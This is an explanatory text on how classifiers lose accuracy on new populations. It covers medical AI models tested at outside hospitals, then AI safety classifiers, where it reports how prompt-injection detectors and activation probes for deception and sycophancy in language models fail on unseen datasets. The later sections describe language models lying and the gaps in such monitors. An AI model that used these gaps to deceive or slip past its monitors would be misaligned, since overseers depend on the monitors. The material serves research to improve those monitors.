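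Both columns of scores come from the same new cases, so harder cases cannot explain the differences. For tumour detection in tissue slides, the benchmark's main comparison uses different slides for each score, with 93.2% on held-out slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a new hospital. Some of that 22.9-point gap could reflect harder slides. For wildlife photos, Koh and colleagues considered this kind of comparison fair because they had randomly assigned a large number of camera sites to training and testing, so neither group should be harder on average. They chose datasets with large drops and left out others where a real shift did little harm, so these figures do not show how large gaps usually are.

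A reference model trained on both populations has to fit both, which may lower its score on the new one and make the new cases look harder than they are. It may also learn too little about the new population if only a small share of its training data comes from there. When Recht and colleagues added about 1,000 of the new CIFAR-10 images to the 50,000 training images, one network's accuracy on the remaining new images was 85.1% and 85.4% in two trials, compared with 84.9% before. We would expect so little change if the new images were simply harder, but 1,000 images may have been too few to make a difference.

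A reference model may also do better because it has learned shortcuts in Hospital B's data or the hospital's labelling habits, rather than more about the disease.

### Comparing the labelling rules

If Hospital B labels 10% of images differently from Hospital A, a classifier that followed Hospital A's rule perfectly would score 90% at Hospital B. A classifier that is 89% accurate by Hospital A's rule would score about 81% if its mistakes were unrelated to the disagreements (0.89 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.10 = 0.812). The 8-point drop would be due entirely to the difference in labeling.

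The chest X-ray study by Cohen and colleagues, who concluded that labels were more to blame than images, covered more than 200,000 X-rays. Fluid in the lungs (edema) and around them (effusion) transferred well between collections, as an enlarged heart did, while pneumonia and "infiltration" did not. The researchers reasoned that a change in the images alone should not leave more than half of the findings performing well and the rest so variable. Slides by Cohen and colleagues show the pattern for one model, trained on the NIH collection from Maryland and tested there and on PadChest, from Spain:

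| Finding | AUC in Maryland | AUC in Spain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.73 | 0.83 | +0.10 |
| Consolidation | 0.82 | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| Mass | 0.88 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| Nodule | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Infiltration | 0.73 | 0.60 | −0.13 |

The model did better on the new population than on the known one for pneumonia and consolidation. One plausible reason is that the Spanish labels for these findings were more consistent than the American ones.

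This reasoning is open to objection, because a change of scanner could also reduce accuracy on some findings more than others. An enlarged heart is visible even in a coarse image, while a nodule may be only a few pixels wide. Direct comparisons of labels are better evidence. One example is the poor agreement on pneumonia described earlier. Cohen and colleagues also compared two projects that had each relabelled NIH images for opacity, a whitish area in the lung, and found 73% agreement, measured by F1. Within one project, the three readers were not unanimous on opacity in 10% of images. The programs that extract labels from radiologists' written reports seem to be a smaller problem. When two of them processed the same reports, they disagreed on at most 0.6% of the clearly positive or negative labels for any finding.

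Cohen and colleagues also found that models trained on a hospital's own data did better there than models trained on larger outside collections. They suspect that the local models were adapting to local labelling habits, and they advise against retraining a classifier for each hospital. Their experiment cannot establish that labelling habits caused the improvement, because local training also adapts a model to the hospital's scanners and patients, which is useful.

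Developers can test the labels more directly by asking one group of readers to label a sample from both populations under one written definition, without knowing the source of each case. For the scanned documents described earlier, relabelling under one set of definitions removed nearly all of an 11-point gap. But relabelling cannot show which hospital's rule is right. Cohen and colleagues note that they did not consider what later happened to the patients, which would help in judging how much the disagreements matter. If trained readers disagree on 10% of images, part of any gap will remain uncertain.

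### Separating the cases from the relation

Even if class frequencies match and both hospitals label by the same rule, a gap could arise because Hospital B sees different patients, or because similar patients there have different outcomes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate these causes by comparing the two populations only on the kinds of cases that both contain.

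One method defines a shared population, in which a kind of case is common only if it is reasonably common in both the known and new populations. If a kind of case has frequency p in the known population and q in the new one, its weight in the shared population is proportional to pq/(p + q). The method then calculates accuracy in steps, moving from the known cases to the shared ones, then switching to the new population's outcomes, and finally moving to the new cases.

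In the earlier example, 80% of Hospital A's patients and 30% of Hospital B's are under 65. At Hospital A, the classifier is 92% accurate on younger patients and 77% accurate on older ones. We now assume it is 4 percentage points less accurate on both groups at Hospital B. The weights are 0.8 × 0.3/1.1 = 0.218 for younger patients and 0.2 × 0.7/0.9 = 0.156 for older ones, so 58% of the shared population is under 65.

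| Patients | Outcomes from | Accuracy | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's mix | Hospital A | 89.0% | |
| Shared mix | Hospital A | 85.8% | 3.2 points (cases) |
| Shared mix | Hospital B | 81.8% | 4.0 points (relation) |
| Hospital B's mix | Hospital B | 77.5% | 4.3 points (cases) |

The change in cases accounts for 7.5 of the 11.5 points and the change in the relation for 4.

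Real cases have too many features to sort into two groups, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to estimate the probability that a case came from the new population. If both populations supply the same number of cases, each known case gets this probability as its weight in the shared mix, and each new case gets one minus it. The shared mix therefore gives the most weight to kinds of case that are equally likely to come from either population, and little to kinds found mostly in one.

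Researchers tested the method on gaps whose causes they knew. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia, without information on education, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the gap to a change in the relation between the data and employment, with a standard error of about one point, and about 2 points to a change in the mix of people. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people who looked alike in the data had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education to the model raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the researchers trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The method attributed about 17 points to the mix of people and almost none to the relation. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy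 from 66% to 73%.

The missing information on education shows that a change in the relation may reflect what the model's inputs record rather than a change in the world. The same is true of the features that a network builds from images. On satellite photos, an ordinary network lost about 7 points, and the method attributed all of them to changes in the cases. A second network, trained to represent old and new photos similarly, also lost about 7 points, but the method attributed 5.3 of them to a change in the relation.

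The method also needs labelled cases from both populations and some overlap between them. If a mark on each X-ray identifies its hospital, the second classifier can separate the images perfectly, and no shared population remains. The method works for accuracy, which is an average over cases, but not directly for F1. It cannot distinguish a different labelling rule from a missing input such as education, so when the relation between inputs and labels changes a lot, developers still have to compare labels and look for unrecorded differences.

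A weak second classifier causes the opposite problem. If it misses a real difference between the cases, the method will wrongly attribute the gap to a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. By that measure, the two sets contained the same kinds of images, yet common networks were about 8 points less accurate on the new one.

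## Internal and external test results in medicine

Medical researchers have long reported separate scores for known and new populations. They call a test on held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data "internal validation", and a test on patients from elsewhere "external validation". Here "validation" means testing, whereas in machine learning a validation set is data for tuning a model.

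### A pneumonia detector in three hospital systems

When Zech, Badgeley and colleagues wrote *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), they knew of no earlier study that had tested neural networks for X-rays on images from outside hospitals. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained the same kind of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and kept all the Indiana images for external testing. The table gives the AUCs, with internal tests in bold.

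| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | **0.750** | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | **0.802** | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | **0.931** | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's images alone. Pooling raised its score because it could recognise which hospital an image came from. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases and the NIH about 80% of the other images, so a program that ignored the lungs and gave every Mount Sinai image the higher score would have an AUC of about (0.91 + 0.80)/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a program and got 0.861.

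Internal scores were significantly higher than external ones in three of five comparisons. Both exceptions were tests on the Indiana data, which included only 39 pneumonia cases. The NIH model's confidence interval on that data was 0.644 to 0.807, so the test could not rule out a fall of 0.10 from its internal score.

The researchers trained a network solely to recognise which hospital an image came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient helped, but removing them would not have been enough to hide the source. In 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

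The same problem can arise inside one hospital. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers had to look through the images themselves to notice that the two departments used different manufacturers' machines and that one stored its images with the colours inverted.

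These results show that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia detectors used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, and only the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Internal AUC (both hospitals) | AUC at Indiana |
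|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as an image's origin became more predictive of the diagnosis, but the score at Indiana did not. The Indiana scores appeared to fall, though this is less certain because the intervals for the five scores overlap. A developer who looked only at internal scores would have chosen the first training set, which gave the lowest score at Indiana.

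Other causes could also have contributed to the gaps in the comparisons with the original data. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The labelling rules also differed, since a Mount Sinai image was labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned the finding as a possibility.

The predicted risks transferred even less well than the rankings. If predicted risks match actual frequencies, a plot of one against the other has a slope of 1. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model on NIH patients and 10.4 for the NIH model on Mount Sinai patients.

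### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

The best-known external test of a commercial product concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score, which hospitals use to trigger alerts. Epic developed the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites.

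In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 admissions to their own hospital. The AUC was 0.63. At the threshold they chose, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and had a specificity of 83%. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of admissions, so those rates imply about 1,700 missed cases and 6,100 false alarms. Only 12% of alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

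Part of this gap may come from the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so this input could make the model look good at predicting what they already knew.

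Other hospitals had results similar to Michigan's. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the sepsis model, covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients, and found an average AUC of 0.65, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.70. Nine of the sites were hospitals in one network, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. All 11 sites scored below Epic's range. The two lowest scores came from the hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of admissions, and the two highest from hospitals with less than 5%. AUC does not depend on how common a disease is, so patients with and without sepsis were probably harder to tell apart at the two lowest-scoring hospitals.

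### What researchers have measured on the newer version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it with its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients and was worse at every site.

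| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerts that were real | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

All four systems had adjusted the model on their own earlier patients, so these scores are not strictly external, and the study resembles the split by date described earlier. Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge the model without this adjustment. The threshold did not transfer between systems, since Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's value of 37. The last row of the table counts patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises ignoring the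 model's scores at that stage, so Michigan's 0.82 does not measure performance on almost a third of its sepsis cases.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version of the model on records from a Massachusetts hospital system and tested it on 198,494 later encounters there. The AUC was 0.85 under a definition for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the usual research definition and 0.94 under one based on hospital quality reporting. The patients and the model's outputs were the same each time, so the differences came from the definition of sepsis.

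The mix of patients also affected the AUC. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and most of those patients were easy to rank below the sepsis cases. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC under the research definition was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Differences in patient mix may explain some of the variation between Wong and colleagues' four sites, since the median stay was 0.2 days at MetroHealth and 0.9 days at Michigan. They also suggest that infections acquired outside the hospital are easier to predict than those that develop during a stay.

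The model also produces a new score every 15 minutes, so researchers have to decide what counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches using data from 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.86 when the researchers used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Comparing a vendor's AUC calculated the first way with a hospital's AUC calculated the second way would therefore show a large gap even if the model had performed identically in both places.

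### How often scores fall

Reviews give a better idea of what usually happens than individual cases, which attract attention because they are striking. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found six models that diagnose from CT or MRI scans and had been tested both internally and externally. All six did worse externally on at least one measure, but the median fall in AUC was only about 0.03.

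The reviewers conclude that specificity suffered most. Their own figures for the four studies that reported it give a more mixed picture:

| Task | Sensitivity, internal to external | Specificity, internal to external |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 or influenza on chest CT | 87.9% to 83.4% | 87.2% to 91.2% |
| Prostate cancer on MRI | 96% to 95% | 68% to 67% |
| Cancer on MRI (another study) | 79.5% to 74.3% | 91% to 92.8% |
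| Neck fractures on CT | 85% to 86% | 94% to 70% |

Only the fracture detector's specificity fell much. Its external patients were older people with injuries, and the reviewers suggest that age-related changes in the spine may have caused false positives. The study included 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, so the specificity of 70% seems to be based on 50 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Two of the other models had lower sensitivity and higher specificity on external patients, which suggests that their outputs shifted, as the eye-disease classifier's did.

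Suleman and colleagues also cite a larger review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology. In that review, 81% did worse on external data, and nearly a quarter lost 0.10 or more in AUC.

Outside imaging, external tests are still uncommon, although reporting guidelines call for them. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, reviewed 47 studies of intensive-care patients, and only 14 included an external test. The results vary widely, as these examples show:

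| Kidney-injury model | Internal AUC | External AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (a neural network), two-day forecast | 0.787 | 0.656 | −0.131 |
| XGBoost (decision trees), first study | 0.880 | 0.780 | −0.100 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.853 | 0.755 | −0.098 |
| XGBoost with severity scores | 0.87 | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| XGBoost, second study | 0.902 | 0.889 | −0.013 |
| XGBoost, third study | 0.940 | 0.951 | +0.011 |

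XGBoost appears near both ends of the table, so the algorithm alone does not determine how much performance drops on external data. The choice of external hospital can matter as much as the algorithm. Another model had an AUC of 0.799 internally, 0.763 on one external set and 0.676 on another.

Some of these figures should be read with caution. The study behind the last row also reports a sensitivity and specificity of 1.000, which is impossible for a model with an AUC of 0.951 on the same cases. Most of the teams compared several algorithms, and Shi and colleagues recorded the best one, which can also make the internal scores too high.

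### External scores that hold up

Accuracy often falls on external tests, but not always. Patel and colleagues also reviewed another Epic product, a score that warns when a hospital patient is getting worse. Its average AUC across 15 external groups of patients was 0.79, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80. Individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so the AUC at a particular hospital could be well below the average.

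In models for uveal melanoma, a rare eye cancer, the external results were about as good as the internal ones or better. Bravo-Gonzalez, Dominguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, found 13 diagnostic studies and described external tests in three of them:

- A model that predicts whether a mole in the eye will become cancerous had an AUC of 0.864 at the hospital that trained it and 0.931 at the Mayo Clinic. The reviewers suggest that moles turned cancerous at different rates in the two groups. A higher rate would not raise the AUC by itself, so the Mayo cases may also have been easier to tell apart.
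- A model that reads photographs of the retina scored 0.885 internally and 0.880 on 53 outside images. But its sensitivity fell from 100% to 80%, while its specificity rose from 74% to 81%.
- A model that uses measurements such as tumour height and distance from the optic nerve scored 0.849 internally and 0.861 on 240 outside patients. Its predicted risks were less accurate there.

The third model received only a short list of features that eye specialists already associate with melanoma. Because it received no images, it could not learn a scanner's quirks, which may be one reason it transferred well.

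Zech and colleagues point out that an external score can be higher than the internal one for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model. For example, developers might train on every available image with error-prone labels, then test on a smaller external set of clear examples picked out by a doctor. The external test is then easier than the internal one, and its labels are better.

Transfer between two hospitals can also be better in one direction than the other. Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, used 1,400 clinical notes from each of two Boston hospitals to identify patients with heart failure. Their best model combined keywords in the notes with billing codes and medications. It reached an AUC of 0.968 when trained on Beth Israel Deaconess and tested on Massachusetts General, but 0.927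 in the other direction, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

The researchers suggest that doctors at the two hospitals classify heart failure differently or record different information. Another possible reason is that heart-failure billing codes were less informative at Beth Israel. In their counts, 48% of the notes from Massachusetts General patients with such a code were positive, compared with 13% of the others. At Beth Israel the shares were 39% and 30%. A model trained at Massachusetts General could therefore have learned to give the codes too much weight for Beth Israel patients. Most of the accuracy came from the notes themselves, though, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

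### What makes an external test weak

An external score close to the internal one is evidence that a model generalises only if the test was precise enough to detect a loss. In *A long short-term memory network with SHAP interpretability for dynamic prediction*, Lei, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict delirium in intensive care. It had an AUC of 0.835 on 70 internal patients and 0.830 on 70 patients from another hospital, and they concluded that it generalised stably. But the confidence interval for each AUC is about 0.23 wide. Using the formula for the standard error of a gap, the difference between the two is 0.005 plus or minus 0.16, so the data are compatible with a serious loss or a large gain. Only 22 of the external patients had delirium, and the number of patients in the smaller class often limits the precision of an AUC more than the total does, as with Indiana's 39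 pneumonia cases among 3,807 images.

An external group can also be too similar to the original one. The two hospitals in the delirium study belong to the same university, and the researchers applied the same entry criteria at both. They compared nine characteristics, such as age and existing illnesses, found no significant differences and treated this as a sound basis for the test. With 70 patients, such a comparison misses many real differences. Diabetes affected 44% of the external patients and 31% of the internal ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the groups are alike, the test shows whether the model works with another hospital's staff and records, which is useful to a sister hospital but shows little about how the model would perform at a hospital with older or sicker patients.

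Testing a classifier at a very different hospital may still not reveal a shortcut that comes from standard medical practice. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. In the NIH collection, many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube, so a network may learn to find the tube. Hospitals elsewhere use the same treatment, so the network could score well there too. But it would miss new patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most and have not had the tube inserted yet.

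Selective publication is harder to detect because readers see only the published results. Bravo-Gonzalez and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish models that perform badly. Small tests make this worse. Suppose 40 teams each have a model whose true AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.78 at a new hospital, and each team's external test has a standard error of 0.06. About five of them will measure 0.85 or more by luck. If only those five publish, readers will see five models that appear to perform as well at the new hospital as at the original one. With a standard error of 0.015, almost no team would get such a result by chance.

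Publication bias can also favor poor results. Researchers who test a company's product have less reason to hide a poor score than its developers do, and a surprising failure may be easier to publish than a confirmation. Because published external results come from teams with different incentives, the share of models in a review that lose accuracy on external tests may be higher or lower than the share among all models in use.

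## Held-out datasets for AI safety classifiers

Researchers who build safety classifiers for language models usually hold out a dataset, much as medical researchers usually hold out a hospital. One kind of classifier, the prompt detector, flags jailbreaks, requests for harmful content and prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email, web page or other text the model will process. Another kind, the probe, is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally. A probe can check the prompt for signs of an attack or the model's answer for signs of deception, and it takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations.

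Both kinds need thousands of labelled examples. Developers usually combine public datasets that other teams wrote or collected for different purposes, and then use the classifier on traffic that may not resemble any of them.

### One probe and three scores

Fomin measured how much this matters with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious. The collection ranged from attempts to extract a password to ordinary office emails. Fomin ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, recorded 4,096 activations from its last layer at the end of the prompt, and trained a linear probe on them. Only the method of testing differed between these scores:

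| Test | How it works | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | Train on a random four-fifths of all the prompts, test on the rest, and repeat five times | 0.996 |
| Held-out test sets | Test on the official test portions of six datasets that also supplied training prompts | 0.997 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | Train on all datasets but one, test on that one, and repeat for each | 0.912 |

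The first two tests use only the known population, so their agreement does not confirm that the probe works on other populations. The probe ranked a random harmless prompt above a random malicious one about 0.4% of the time in the first test and 8.8% of the time in the third.

The way Fomin combined the results may account for part of the drop. The 0.912 pools the outputs of 17 separately trained probes (Fomin merged two datasets that used the same system prompt), and their outputs may be on slightly different scales. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets, where this problem does not arise:

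| Dataset | Accuracy on its held-out test set | Accuracy when left out of training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
| Enron (office emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
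| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

The Enron emails are all harmless, so every flag is a false alarm. A probe trained without Enron emails flagged 17.4% of them, compared with 0.8% for a probe trained with them. The gap on Deepset means little because the test set has only 116 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points. The two columns also use different samples of prompts.

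Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models:

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

The four probes look almost identical under cross-validation. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin chose the layer based on its accuracy on the left-out datasets, so those models' scores on new populations may be slightly too high.

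Results on a single dataset varied much more. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the tool-response attacks in InjecAgent, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, probing a middle layer caught 28.7% of them and probing the last layer caught 64.8%. Two datasets of the same kind can also give very different results. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench.

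Accuracy can also drop when a type of attack is held out of training. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a text classifier was 100.0% accurate on a random split and 75.5% accurate when the researchers kept three types of attack out of training. Shared templates probably helped the classifier on the random split, where 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

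### How a dataset gives away the label

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. A probe can therefore learn that anything formatted like an Enron email is harmless and anything formatted like a Mosscap prompt is an attack. These associations help under cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both training and testing, but they can't help with a dataset the probe hasn't seen.

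Fomin tested how easily the datasets could be told apart by training a classifier to identify the source of each prompt. Using features from a sparse autoencoder, the classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable pattern. With the activations that the main probe used, the classifier was right 89.1% of the time.

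Fomin then looked for features that the safety classifier used only because of particular datasets. For each feature, Fomin divided its weight in a classifier trained without one dataset by its weight in a classifier trained on everything, and took the lowest ratio across all the datasets. If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 without Mosscap, the ratio is at most 0.15, so most of its apparent value came from Mosscap. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if the ratio was below 0.5. On the Llama model, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts (28%), compared with 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and on the Llama model 0.3 would give 14% and 0.7 would give 56%. Six of the 14 shortcuts separated malicious from harmless prompts well overall, so checking how often each feature appeared in the two classes would not have exposed them.

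This makes dataset recognition a likely explanation for the gap, but Fomin does not claim to have proved it. Removing all 14 features barely changed the average AUC on the datasets with both classes, which went from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried much the same information. Single-class datasets can't explain the whole gap. On five datasets with a more even mix of malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when Fomin left the dataset out of training than under cross-validation. These datasets must have regularities that do not carry over to others, such as a typical length or phrasing.

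Leaving out one dataset may understate the problem if similar datasets remain in training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Also, 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless, had an exact copy in another dataset, and Fomin expects that removing them would widen the gap.

### Remedies that did not close the gap

If the probe is recognising datasets, it seems natural to stop it from doing so, or to change how much each dataset counts in training. Fomin tried seven such remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B:

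| Remedy | Change in the leave-one-dataset-out score |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that learns to name the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 points |
| The same, with milder weights | −0.5 points |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
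| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 points |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 points |

None of the remedies came close to closing a gap of 8 points or more. Fomin did not try every setting, and the first remedy's results varied between runs, so a better-tuned version might narrow the gap further.

Removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset was the most informative failure. Detection rose by 21.4 points on one set of malicious emails but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The probe's weights also overlapped with the dataset-identifying directions by 9.2%, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help identify attacks too, so deleting it will also make attacks harder to identify.

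Tehabsim and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a detector that compares new prompts with a set of examples. When they added examples resembling one family of jailbreaks, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100% on one language model, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On another model, detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of the targeted family did not improve.

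### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

Deception probes pose a further difficulty because researchers have to create examples of a model lying. Researchers commonly put the same true statement after an instruction to pretend to be honest and after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They cut off the end of the statement and train the probe to distinguish the model's activations under the two instructions.

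Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested such a probe on ten datasets of more realistic deception. Its average AUC was 0.689, with 0.984 on one dataset and 0.374 on another. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. When they trained a probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the other 20%, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A developer who had only one of those nine datasets and split it at random would therefore have reported a nearly perfect probe. Better training instructions, chosen using a few cases from three of the datasets, raised the average only to 0.721. Picking the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797.

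A low score on new data could also mean that the model's activations do not contain the relevant information. Yoo and Skapars (2026) checked this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, using the kind of reference model described earlier. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets, where its AUC was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained on the new datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations did contain the information, but the first probe had learned the wrong way to extract it. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports the same pattern for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct.

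Yoo and Skapars also found that a probe trained only on role-playing data could do much better if it used a small, well-chosen part of the activations. This raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.929 on one dataset, but they needed labelled cases from that dataset to choose the part. When a language model chose from descriptions of what each part seemed to represent, without any new data, the AUC rose to 0.881 on that dataset but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on the hardest one.

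Some of what the probes learn instead of deception is known. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built test sets in which relying on a suspected shortcut gives the wrong result. In one, the model is told to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The true answer appears in round brackets and a false one in square brackets, so a probe that has learned to detect disobedience will flag the truth. Two other sets did the same for answers that the model considers unlikely and for answers that contradict the beliefs of a character it is playing. Each of eight probes from earlier work failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers also trained a new probe, partly on answers that conflict with instructions, and it passed all three. These tests can rule out only the shortcuts that researchers have thought of.

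### Detection at 1% false alarms

A classifier with a high AUC can still do badly at the threshold in use. A monitor needs a threshold that makes false alarms rare, because most of the traffic it checks is harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations each day need attention. At a 10% false-alarm rate, staff would have to review 9,990 harmless conversations a day, compared with 999 at a 1% rate. Researchers therefore also report the detection rate at 1% false alarms, which is the share of real cases a classifier catches when it flags 1 in 100 harmless conversations.

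Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, give both figures for probes on Llama-3.1-8B. One kind looks for deception, another for conversations where much is at stake, such as a request for help with a failing dam. The third looks for sycophancy, here meaning that the model agrees with a user's false claim. The table shows results for one design, which learns which words to give the most weight:

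| Probe | AUC, known | AUC, new | Detection at 1% false alarms, known | Detection at 1% false alarms, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.657 | too few cases | 4.9% |
| High stakes | 0.996 | 0.755 | 94.4% | 7.3% |
| Sycophancy | 0.974 | 0.861 | 86.5% | 5.0% |

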